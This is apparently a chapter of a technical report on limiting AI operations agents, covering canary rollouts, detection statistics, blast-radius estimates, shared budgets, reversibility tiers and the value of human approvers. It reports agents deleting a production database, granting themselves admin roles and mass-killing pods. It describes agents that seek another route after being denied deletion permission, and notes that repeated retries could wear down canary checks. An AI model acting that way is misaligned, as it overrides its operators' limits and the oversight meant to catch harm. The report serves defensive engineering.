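Every new service at Meta starts with default checks on processor use, memory, crashes and errors, and most owners never alter them. Meta's checks on connected services can help when a change breaks a kind of request that only one other service sends. Those failures may barely affect the changed service's average but stand out in the other service's error rate.

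False alarms were the main operating problem. When checks failed often for no good reason, engineers stopped investigating them. Meta began labelling failures as real or false every day and showing owners the results. It also let owners test a revised check on 30 days of past data, including known incidents, before using it. Within a year, the false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers then classified 500 random failures and found that the reported rate was only about 0.5% too low. KL and colleagues don't report a rate for faults the checks missed, so the improvement doesn't show that the checks now catch more.

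*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's equivalent, which already evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The service returns only a pass or fail, and the rollout tool takes any action. Owners can set their own tests, but by default the service learns from past rollouts which differences are normal. Engineers therefore don't have to work out the statistics themselves, but if someone keeps retrying a harmful change, the service eventually classifies the harm as normal.

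Meta's labels also depend partly on whether engineers retried a change after a rollback. An agent told to get its change deployed could retry many times in an hour and so weaken the checks at either company. A simple precaution is to cap an agent's retries and exclude them from the data used to tune the checks.

Cloudflare has extended staged rollout to configuration changes with Snapstone, a system built after its two outages in late 2025. Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses the change if a step fails. Teams could stage configuration changes before, but it took each team a lot of work and they did it inconsistently. Now a team can define any unit of configuration, such as a data file or an off switch, and Snapstone stages it wherever it is used.

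Snapstone protects only the settings that teams bring into it, and Cloudflare began with the configuration pipelines it judged high-risk. A setting that nobody has recognised as dangerous may still go out without a staged rollout.

### How small a harm a canary can detect

Suppose the canary and the control group each handle 20,000 requests an hour, and 0.1% of requests normally fail, so each group has about 20 errors an hour. A faulty change that raises the canary's error rate to 0.15% would give it about 30.

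If the change were harmless, each error would be equally likely to fall in either group. The table shows how often chance alone would give the canary at least this large a share of the errors.

| Time | Canary errors | Control errors | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 20 | 10% |
| 2 hours | 60 | 40 | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 90 | 60 | 0.9% |
| 4 hours | 120 | 80 | 0.3% |

These counts are averages, so a real canary may have more or fewer errors. A test that allows a 5% chance of a false alarm would detect this fault just over a third of the time after one hour, and nearly 90% of the time after four hours. A service with a hundredth of the traffic would need 400 hours to reach the same detection rate, which is longer than most bake times.

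The probabilities hold only if engineers choose one time in advance and test once, but in practice they check early and repeatedly. Checking four times at equal intervals, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 13%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix checked repeatedly and got too many false alarms. The paper's solution is a sequential test, which stays valid however often anyone checks.

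Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give a sequential test for counts of errors. With two groups of equal size and no prior assumption about how the errors will split, it reduces to:

odds = 2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n, a))

Here n is the total number of errors, a is the number in the canary, and C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n. Engineers stop the rollout when the odds reach 20. If the change makes no difference, the chance that the odds ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20.

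In the example, the odds are about 4.8 after four hours and take a little over five and a half hours to reach 20. So being able to check the results at any time means small faults take longer to confirm. But if the error rate jumped to 1%, the canary would have about 200 errors an hour against 20 in the control group, and the odds would typically pass 20 in just over three minutes.

Sequential tests can detect faults quickly in large services. At Netflix, one test took 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped videos from playing, and another took about 65 seconds to detect slower starts. The old method would have taken at least 30 minutes. Lindon and colleagues note that the test takes longer when data arrives slowly, as it does from rarely used devices. Many internal tools that an agent might change have just as little traffic.

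More traffic doesn't help if the canary contains none of the units that the change would harm. Suppose an agent shortens log retention for 1,000 services, and three of them feed jobs that read older logs. If a canary covers a random share f of the services, and k services are at risk, the probability that it includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If three services are at risk, a 1% canary has about a 3% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% canary has a 27% chance. A 95% chance would require a canary covering 63% of all services, which would no longer limit the damage much. Even then, the problem would be noticed only if someone were measuring the right job.

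The same arithmetic limits what can be inferred from an agent's good record. If an agent has taken 30 actions without harm, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 9.5%, because an agent with that rate would get through 30 actions safely 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 harmless actions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) applies the same calculation to a statistical simulation with no harmful results in 3,000 runs, and the upper limit is still about 0.1%. These limits assume that future actions will resemble past ones.

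### When an agent's action is suitable for staging

In April 2022, engineers at the software company Atlassian ran a script to delete an outdated app from customers' sites. They first ran it on 30 sites, where it removed only the app. When they ran it on the rest, it deleted 883 entire sites belonging to 775 customers.

Atlassian (2022) explains that the first 30 IDs came from an earlier list and referred to the app. For the second run, one team mistakenly gave another the IDs of whole sites. The deletion command accepted either kind without a warning. Reviewers checked which command the script called but not what the IDs referred to, and the test environment didn't contain those IDs. Monitoring detected nothing because the script deleted the sites through a standard process. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

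By the calculation above, 30 successes could at best have shown that fewer than about one deletion in ten would go wrong, and these 30 were no evidence about the second list. An operator can extend the results of a canary to the rest of a system only if the early units resemble the later ones. Choosing the first batch at random from the final list is the simplest way to ensure this. If Atlassian's engineers had first deleted 10 sites from the second list and checked what had disappeared before continuing, they would have lost 10 sites instead of 883.

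The resemblance can also weaken over time. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when a company tests a new machine-learning model on live data, the data may shift during the comparison. A canary that passed on a quiet Sunday may therefore be a poor predictor of how the change will behave on Monday.

The comparison requires that **the action divides into similar units**, such as servers, customers or records, so that some can get the change while others don't. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) contrasts ordinary software, where engineers can split traffic between copies, with a robot that has a single actuator. The robot has no second copy to serve as a control, so the new version has to run in a simulator alongside it. A company's only billing database has the same problem. Engineers can try a command on a copy, but the copy won't show which other systems depend on the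 original.

A canary also works only if **harm appears in a measured signal within the bake time**. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one job when a system processes long jobs. If the finance team's reconciliation runs once a month, a canary for log retention might have to last a month. The canary must also not affect the control group's measurements. If the two groups share a database, a bad canary can slow both equally, and comparing them will show no difference. Google therefore recommends fixed limits as well as comparisons.

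Finally, **the operator must be able to reverse the step**. Staging an irreversible action still helps somewhat, because it limits the loss to the first batch. But each failed canary then destroys real data, so the first batch has to be very small, and few problems show up in a batch that size.

An agent has to plan a rollout so that the intermediate states are safe, as well as the start and end. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, notes that a change may be correct in its final state and still be unsafe while someone is applying it. For instance, moving traffic from one network link to another could overload the second link if the agent hasn't raised that link's capacity first.

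### Five kinds of agent action

The table applies these conditions to five things that an operations agent might do.

| Action | Similar units | Prompt signal | Reversible | Early units like later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code release | Yes | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Settings change | Usually | Sometimes | Usually | Usually |
| Bulk data edit | Yes | Rarely | If someone saved the old values | If the order is random |
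| Permission change | Usually | Sometimes for removals, rarely for grants | The permission, but not a leak | Often not |
| One-off deletion | No | Often too late | Only with a delay or backup | No later units |

**Code releases** suit staging best, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The main new difficulty with agents is the volume of changes. AWS starts with the smallest possible unit, such as one virtual machine, and then moves through its regions in waves (AWS, 2021). According to Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, a typical pipeline waits at least one hour after deploying to the single machine, 12 hours after the first regional wave and two to four hours after each later one. It may also wait for a minimum amount of traffic, such as 100 requests of a certain type.

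A change therefore spends at least 13 hours in the early stages. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. A team that followed both practices could start fewer than two rollouts a day. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes tripled after staff began relying on AI. Such a company has to put more changes into each rollout or let rollouts overlap. Cloudflare lets them overlap for Workers, its service for running customers' programs, and started more than 50 Workers deployments in one week. Either choice makes it harder to tell which change caused a fault, and a rollback may undo harmless changes as well.

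**Settings changes** can go through the same staged rollout as code. AWS deploys rate limits and feature flags through a separate pipeline with the same automatic rollback it uses for code. This works only if the agent cannot write to production by another route. Some settings, such as the address of a shared database, have a single value for the whole company, so there is no control group.

Even a staged route does little good when the harm appears late and nobody can undo it, as with the log-retention change.

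An agent can easily start a **bulk data edit** with a small batch, but wrong data rarely causes errors. Suppose an agent corrects the country on 200,000 customer records and gets some of them wrong. Every page still loads, and the mistakes appear when a parcel or tax form goes to the wrong place.

The operator therefore needs a task-specific signal, such as a person checking a random sample of edited records. If all 30 records in a sample are correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%, or 20,000 customers. If all 300 in a larger sample are correct, it could still be about 1%, or 2,000 customers. The sample should come from the whole list, because an agent that works in order of customer number would start with the oldest accounts, which may have a different format. The agent should also save the old values before it begins.

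**Permission changes** behave differently depending on whether they add or remove access. Removing access can produce a clear signal, because someone's request fails, but that request may come long after the bake time. AWS recommends continually comparing the permissions that people and programs hold with those they use, and removing the surplus. This tedious work suits an agent. But an agent that looked at the past two weeks could easily remove the finance job's access to the logs. Before enforcing the new rules, it would be safer to record which requests they would have refused over at least one monthly cycle.

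When an agent grants too much access, nothing fails, so a canary would look healthy. It could even look healthier than the control group because fewer requests are refused. The harm comes later, if someone misuses the access. Revoking it then won't recover data that has already leaked, so reviewing the grant beforehand is more useful than staging it.

A **one-off deletion**, such as that of PocketOS's storage volume, cannot have a canary because there is only one target, and the first step deletes it. A trial on a copy would only confirm that the command works, which was already known. Such an action needs a limit, a delay or an approval before it happens.

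### Which failure classes a canary catches

Earlier sections described outages in each failure class, mostly ones that staged rollout missed. The table generalises from them.

| Class | Does a canary catch it? | What improves the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Often, when old and new versions conflict; seldom, when the fault needs rare timing | Keeping both versions running together for longer |
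| Delayed effect | Only if the harm or its trend appears within the bake time | Trend checks; a longer bake |
| Unexercised path | Only if the canary's traffic triggers the faulty part | Counting how often the new code runs; test inputs |
| Hidden dependency | Only if someone measures the dependent system | Running the checks of connected services |
| Wrong target | Sometimes, if the operation covers many units; not if it covers one | Confirming the target before the first step |
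| Ungoverned route | No, because the change never meets a canary | Moving the route into a staged system |

Canarying is best at catching conflicts between versions, because it runs the old and new versions together, the condition that triggers them. In AWS's heartbeat example, the first updated server would lose its connections almost at once, and the rollout would stop with one server affected. The race between AWS's Enactors, by contrast, required a rare delay and could happen without a new version.

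A canary can miss a fault on a rarely used code path. If one request in a million triggers the fault, a canary with 20,000 requests an hour has about an 8% chance of receiving such a request in four hours. Even then, one more error wouldn't stand out from the usual 80. The chance of catching the fault is zero if no request can trigger it until someone loads new data after the canary ends, as in Google's outage of June 2025.

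Changes made to the wrong target vary the most in whether a canary can catch them. With the year-old configurations from Sillito and Kutomi's interviews, the dependent services failed promptly, so a canary would probably have stopped the deployment after a few servers. A canary would not have helped GitLab, where the engineer was on the wrong server and the command acted on all of that server's data.

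Agents appear most prone to acting on the wrong target or missing a hidden dependency, and a canary catches these mistakes only under favourable conditions. Canaries are most dependable at catching faulty code that fails quickly under normal traffic, which human engineers also write. Staged rollout is still worth requiring for every agent change that can use it, since the agent has to do little more than wait. But a long record of passed canaries is weak evidence that an agent follows unstated norms.

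### Canarying a new version of the agent

Engineers can also canary changes to the agent itself, such as a new model, prompt, memory or set of tools, by giving a small share of tasks to the new version. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a customer-support agent whose new versions start with 1% to 5% of traffic. Engineers watch measures such as the error rate and how often the agent passes a conversation to a person.

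Canarying an action tests whether a specific edit or release is safe to roll out further, while canarying the agent tests whether its new version does worse than the old one on typical tasks. An agent can pass its canary and still delete the wrong database the next day, because the canary happened to include no task with that hazard.

Customer support agents handle many short conversations, but infrastructure agents usually have fewer tasks and make rarer, more damaging errors. Suppose an infrastructure agent takes 2,000 actions a month, and its new version gets 5% of them. The old version causes harm once in 1,000 actions, and the new one once in 200. The new version then takes 100 actions a month, and there is a 61% chance that none of them causes harm, even though it causes harm five times as often as the old version.

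Rollback is also weaker for agents than for ordinary software. Lonkar notes that it restores the agent's earlier configuration but not the records the agent changed or the messages it sent. Lonkar therefore recommends splitting live traffic only for agents that only read data, such as one that writes summaries. An agent that can modify records should start in shadow mode, where it proposes actions without carrying them out, or ask for approval. The version must also stay fixed during the canary, because if the agent rewrites its own prompt or memory halfway through, the engineers are no longer testing the version they started with.

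Lonkar hasn't tried this framework on a real agent. Shadow mode is also limited for long tasks. Once the new version proposes a step that differs from the old version's, it receives no result for that step, so engineers learn how it would begin the task but not what it would do ten steps later.

In spring 2026, changes that made Anthropic's coding agent worse got through extensive testing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes, none of which altered the underlying models.

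The first, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, deliberately trading some quality for a faster agent. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users noticed a larger difference, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The second was a bug in a change that took effect on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the agent was supposed to discard its old reasoning once, to save processing. Instead, it discarded earlier reasoning at every later turn, so it forgot why it had made its choices and began to repeat itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from engineers trying to reproduce it. They took more than a week to find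 the cause, and the bug was fixed on 10 April.

The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction for the agent to keep the text between its actions to 25 words, and its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

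A gradual rollout might have caught the second change, but only with the right metric. The bug also made the agent reprocess text that would normally have been stored, so comparing the amount of reprocessing in resumed sessions with and without the change would have given a direct signal. An average over all sessions could have hidden the difference.

The third change would have been harder to catch. If the success rate fell from 70% to 67%, engineers would need about 3,800 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Claude Code has enough users for that, but a single company's operations agent may not. Engineers would also need to know which tasks had succeeded, and users seldom report this. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked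 like a vague, inconsistent decline.

Anthropic has promised to run broader tests on every change to the agent's main instructions, and to add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the agent less capable. This helps its customers only indirectly, because they don't control the rollout. A company that used Claude Code to manage its infrastructure that spring could have received three changes to its agent in six weeks without releasing anything itself.

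## Limiting, undoing and approving agents' actions

PocketOS's agent deleted the production database with a single nine-second request, so there was no early stage in which to notice the mistake. When engineers can't carry out an action in stages, they can still restrict what the agent can reach, keep a way to undo the damage, or ask a person to approve the action first.

### Separate credentials

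An agent can damage only what its credentials let it change. A sensible arrangement gives the agent its own identity, which can read production but not write to it, and keeps write credentials out of its reach. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (2026), Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says that every agent at his company has its own identity, so the logs show whether an engineer did something or an agent did it on the engineer's behalf. He also says that fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and the system generates a narrower policy for each task.

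Microsoft's operations agent can use an administrator's permissions for a single step. If it has only read access and a user asks it to restart a service, it asks an administrator to authorise the restart. According to Microsoft, the agent doesn't keep the administrator's permissions and goes back to its own identity afterwards. The restart has to wait for the administrator's approval, which can take a long time if the administrator is asleep.

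This separation fails if the agent can find a stronger credential, as at PocketOS, or if someone grants it too much access. Agents can also grant too much access when they set it up for others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A classifier, a separate model that checks each action before it runs, blocked the request.

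Narrow credentials also can't stop an agent from misusing access that its task needs. The log-retention change, for example, needed only permission to edit log settings. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants described agents that did more than asked without crossing any permission boundary.

An agent may also treat a refusal as an obstacle. Brandwine describes agents that are assigned to upgrade a database and fixate on deleting and recreating it. If told they lack permission to delete it, they look for another way. In his experience, explaining that the deletion would disrupt production works much better. He gives no figures, but Wang and colleagues measured a similar gain from warnings that state the consequence.

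### Estimating the blast radius

Before an action runs, a program can estimate how much it could damage. The text of the command is a poor guide, so the estimate should start from the resources that the command would touch:

1. Do a dry run, which lists the targets without changing them. For Cloudflare's address clean-up, the list would have contained all 4,306 blocks.
2. Add the services that depend on those targets. A shared database counts as every service that reads it.
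3. Follow the replication. In Google's outage of June 2025, every region had a copy of the faulty policy within seconds, so a write to one regional database had a worldwide blast radius. A live replica is no protection against deletion either, because it copies the deletion.
4. Cross out every backup that the same action, or the same credential, could delete. Then note the age of the newest copy left.
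5. Check that the tools for reversing the action don't depend on its target, as Cloudflare's did when an employee shut down the R2 Gateway.

Suppose a company runs 40 databases, and an agent is about to delete a table in one of them. Counting databases gives a blast radius of 2.5%. But access records show that 12 of the company's 40 services read the table, so counting services gives 30%. One of the 12 handles logins, so every user would lose access, and the right figure is 100%. In other cases, even the highest estimate may be too low, because it includes only dependencies that someone has recorded or a log has captured.

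At PocketOS, the first step would have returned a single storage volume, which looks harmless. The second step would have shown that the volume held every customer's bookings, and the fourth would have shown that the newest independent backup was three months old.

Before an agent runs a git command that could discard unsaved work, Anthropic's classifier already receives the current state of the project, so it can check whether any such work would be lost. Slides from a 2025 conference for reliability engineers, published by USENIX, propose that an agent attach a dry-run preview, a reason and a ticket link to every change, then wait for a person to confirm it.

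### Caps and shared budgets

A cap limits how many things one action can change, or how fast. In 2017, one overly broad removal command started a major outage of Amazon's S3 storage service. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) summarises Amazon's lesson as "bound what any single command can do".

Caps on how much an agent can change at once work without judging the agent's reasons. In another incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier caught this, but a rule against touching more than 20 pods at once would have caught it too. That rule would delay an engineer with a good reason to restart all 2,000, and it wouldn't protect a single valuable target, such as the one volume that PocketOS's agent deleted.

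Caps on each action also fail when many agents act at once. Suppose 50 agents respond to the same alarm, and each may change 1% of a company's servers. If they all choose different servers, they change 50% of them. If each chooses at random, some of their choices overlap, and the expected share is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

A service that needs 70% of its servers at peak hours would go down in either case, though every agent stayed within its cap.

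The remedy is a budget that all the agents share. Suppose the company allows changes to at most 200 of its 10,000 servers (2%) at a time. An agent must reserve the specific servers it wants to change before touching them, and the reservation fails if it would push the total above 200. The agent releases the servers only after they have passed their health checks for the full bake time. With 100 servers per agent and a bake time of one hour, only two agents can work at once, so all 50 agents need 25 hours instead of one. Part of the budget must therefore be set aside for urgent repairs.

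The budget has to check the total and record the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents can both see room for 100 more servers and both go ahead. The same flaw let AWS's Enactor apply an outdated plan. The team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, already uses an indivisible step to prevent duplicate tickets. Ten agents can notice the same incident and still file only one ticket, because their shared tracker accepts a new record only under a set condition (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*).

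Changes made by people and scripts must count toward the same budget as the agents' changes, or the budget won't limit the total. The company also needs a second limit on changes per day or week. With only the first limit, the 50 agents could still change half of the servers in about a day, and a fault that takes three days to appear would be on all of those servers before anyone could notice it.

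### Ways to undo an action

**Deletion protection** prevents a resource from being deleted until someone turns the protection off. It adds one step to a deletion, and DataTalks.Club's database didn't have it. An agent with permission to turn it off may do so as just another step in its task, so that permission should belong to a different identity.

**Delayed deletion** hides a resource immediately but erases it later. Hiding it is essential because, if the finance team's job could still read the old logs during the delay, it would keep working and nobody would complain until the logs were gone. Every way of deleting a resource must have the same delay, but at Railway only the dashboard had one.

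The delay before deleted data is permanently erased should be longer than the gap between uses of that data. Suppose a job reads data every 30 days, and an agent deletes it at a random point in that cycle. A 48-hour delay has about a 7% chance of including the next run, and a seven-day delay has about a 23% chance. A 35-day delay always includes a run and leaves people at least five days to react. The company has to pay for the extra storage, and data that must disappear quickly, such as a leaked password, needs an exception.

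**Snapshots** record the state of a system at one moment. An automatic snapshot taken just before an agent acts is more useful than last night's backup, as long as the agent can't delete it and engineers have practised restoring from it. Nobody at GitLab had practised restoring from its nightly backups, so the company didn't know they were failing.

Restoring a snapshot also discards every change made after it. If an agent damages customer records on Monday and someone notices on Thursday, restoring Monday's database would erase three days of orders. If the system saves the old value of each field the agent changes, a repair can restore only those fields. Even then, it should skip any field that a customer has since corrected.

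A **compensating action** offsets a change that can't be undone. If an agent charges 400 customers twice, the company can send 400 refunds, but a refund doesn't cancel an overdraft fee that the customer's bank has charged. An agent that gets no reply to a refund request may also send it again and refund the customer twice, so each refund needs a unique number that lets the payment system ignore the repeat. Engineers should write the compensating action before the agent acts, so that they find out in advance whether one exists.

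### Authority by reversibility

Even with these methods, some actions are much easier to undo than others, so teams can give an agent more authority over the easier ones. The defaults below are one reasonable starting point.

| Reversibility | Examples | Default authority |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable in minutes | Restarting one of many servers; changing a setting and keeping the old value | The agent acts alone within the shared budget and reports what it did |
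| Restorable with loss | Editing many records after a snapshot | The agent acts after an automatic snapshot; the data's owner approves anything above a set loss |
| Correctable only by a new action | Charging customers; sending them email | The owner of the process approves the targets and the compensating action |
| Final | Erasing the only copy of something; sending data outside the company | The agent prepares the action but can't run it; two people approve, one of them from a team that uses the resource |

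An unfamiliar action should count as irreversible until someone has shown that it can be undone. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the product. Shortening log retention soon becomes irreversible on Amazon's CloudWatch, but on Azure it can be reversed for 30 days.

A reversible action can still do a lot of harm at once. Restarting a company's only billing database takes minutes, but every payment fails during that time. An action with a large blast radius therefore needs approval even if it is in the top row.

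Engineers can often move an action up the table by making it easier to undo. If a deleted volume is kept for 35 days, they can restore it in minutes, so no one has to judge the deletion request correctly in the middle of the night. Developers seem to want such safeguards too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents what would make them grant more autonomy. More than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

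### Practice in 2026

Accounts of Amazon's sign-off rules conflict. After the Kiro incident, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access, but The Stack noted that AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. After the retail outages in March, the Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. Roytburg cites internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

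Amazon has denied introducing new rules for engineers who use AI tools. This fits NDTV's description of a 90-day reset if the reset's two reviews apply to every change on the critical systems, whether or not AI was involved. The denial conflicts with a special sign-off for AI-assisted changes, and no public document shows which account is right.

The Kiro team's own agent has much less authority, with read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. It investigates alarms about the service that carries users' requests to AI models. Somarouthu describes one that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on call only had to decide what to do next. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the team can put gates on the rest, which is about six calls in a session of 200. Increasingly, the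 agent also drafts fixes, which a person must review.

Somarouthu calls the reads safe and reversible, which is mostly true. However, a heavy query can slow a database that is already in trouble, and Wu and colleagues point out that a read can expose a password. The 96.9% figure is for an agent whose job is to diagnose, and an agent that carried out repairs would make far more writes.

Microsoft recommends running its operations agent in review mode on production systems. In this mode, read operations run immediately and, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, only administrators can approve the agent's actions. Microsoft suggests moving to autonomous mode "when you're confident in the pattern", but people easily become confident too soon. A few dozen harmless actions are weak evidence of safety, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue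 and deadlines more than trust.

In Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for building agents, an agent can hand control back to a person, who can change the details of an action before anything runs instead of only approving or rejecting it (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). With the log-retention change, an approver who knew about the finance team's job could set 60 days instead of refusing the request.

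In December 2026, NeuBird, which sells operations agents, launched a product that puts an agent in the role of incident commander, the person who normally directs the response to an outage. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, Stevens (2026) quotes the company's president as saying that the agent can roll out security patches under customers' "approvals and gates" within milliseconds to seconds. Nobody can read a change that fast, so the approvals must be automatic rules or permissions given in advance.

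### Agents as first responders

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond first when something breaks. Companies set their alerts to go off rarely because each one may wake an engineer. If having an agent investigate an alert costs almost nothing, a company can watch for much weaker signals, such as a 3% rise in its slowest response times. The agent would investigate every alert, fix what it can, and page a person only when it gets stuck, with the evidence ready for them.

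Tane also wants agents to check each change against the live system for possible harms before release. This could reveal hidden dependencies. For example, an agent that looked for readers of the payment logs would probably find the finance team's job, if the access records went back far enough. Tane is building a product on this idea, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies that such agents are a form of automatic control. A controller has to be complex to handle many situations, but its complexity makes the whole system harder for people to understand. Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents. The danger is a rare incident they can't handle, in which they try a repair, make things worse and keep trying. People then join late and have to deal with the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs,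 and agents that may still be acting.

Simpler automation has already behaved this way, as in the outages at AWS and Azure where it kept removing or restarting parts that were working properly.

Tane's plan depends on agents recognising when a task is beyond their ability. The rebuilt incidents give little support for that, since in 164 harmful sessions the agent never named the hazard before acting. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, also urges caution, finding AI excellent at reading logs but weaker at telling causes from coincidences, and a repair depends on identifying the right cause.

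Still, the two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Tane wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, and advises teams to start by giving an agent read-only access and comparing its conclusions with their own for two weeks. Hochstein's scenario requires agents that can change production without asking. An agent with read-only access can't compete with engineers for control of the system, though it can still mislead them.

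When agents do make repairs, limiting their attempts would reduce the danger. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, but after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. Similarly, an operations agent could make one attempt, then reverse it and page someone if the metrics don't improve. Incidents that a second attempt would have fixed would then have to wait for a person. Engineers also need a switch that stops every agent and doesn't depend on the failing system.

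### What a human approver adds

Approval works only if the approver reads the request, and people soon stop reading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, and the breakdown of results below is based on the published totals.

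| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone caught 89.0% of the commands. Together with the testers, it would have caught 89.6%, so the people added almost nothing.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers responsible for a real system would probably do better. Anthropic was also promoting the classifier, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

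Studies of real work find the same tendency, though less starkly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that better code could explain both changes.

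Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't necessarily review their agents' actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often let some type of action through without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than the others, so knowing about the danger isn't enough to make developers check actions closely.

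Asking users to approve an agent's actions doesn't always prevent damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user didn't have enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

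Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. Many of the plan rejections may concern taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. The difference between approving large decisions and approving individual actions also explains how Amazon can require peer review for production access while Brandwine warns that people who approve action after action soon do it badly.

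Even an attentive approver can miss a change that breaks an unstated norm. To stop the log-retention change, an approver must know that finance needs the logs, see from the prompt that the change deletes them, and read the prompt properly. Suppose these are independent and have chances of 10%, 50% and 50%. The approver then stops the change 2.5% of the time. Perfect attention would raise that only to 5%. Sending the request instead to someone with a 90% chance of knowing the norm would raise it from 2.5% to 22.5%, and also stating the deletion in the prompt would raise it to 45%.

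An approver who doesn't know the norm can still notice an obviously wrong target, ask who else uses the resource, and take responsibility for the decision. Classifiers and dry runs can catch many of the wrong targets without the fatigue that affects human approvers. The approver's distinctive contribution is knowledge that the agent and the checks lack, so a company should choose approvers for that knowledge. Microsoft's rule selects people with administrator rights, and the rule reported at Amazon selects senior engineers. Neither rule would necessarily send the log-retention request to the finance team, although the logs' access records would show which team's automated job had been reading them.

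## Testing whether the safeguards catch such changes

Sending the log-retention request to the finance team should stop the change, but a company won't know until it tests this. Its engineers can make the change on purpose in an isolated copy of their systems and see which safeguard, if any, stops it. They can do the same with changes that caused past outages.

### Seeded changes and harmless twins

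A seeded change is one that engineers know to be harmful and put through the checks as a test. The details of each seeded change come from the coding sheet for postmortems. For example, a change based on Cloudflare's R2 outage of March 2025 would delete the old storage keys while production still needs them.

Each seeded change should have a harmless twin, the same operation in circumstances where it breaks no norm. The R2 twin deletes the old keys after production has switched to the new ones. The log-retention twin makes the same cut from 90 days to 30, but in a copy of the system where the finance team's job reads only 20 days of logs. An alert on any large cut in retention would stop both versions, so the test would show that the alert doesn't distinguish harmful cuts from harmless ones.

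*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of AI reviewers with 50 scenarios. Each scenario puts one operation, such as a refund, in two contexts that permit it and two that forbid it, so a reviewer that always approves or always refuses is wrong half the time.

Before using a pair, engineers should run a deliberately careless script on both versions, as Wang and colleagues did with their rebuilt incidents. The script must cause harm in the seeded version but not in the twin. Producing a pair that passes this check can be hard. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) describes an attempt to seed faults in 20 pairs of overlapping agent-written changes, none of which produced a usable measurement.

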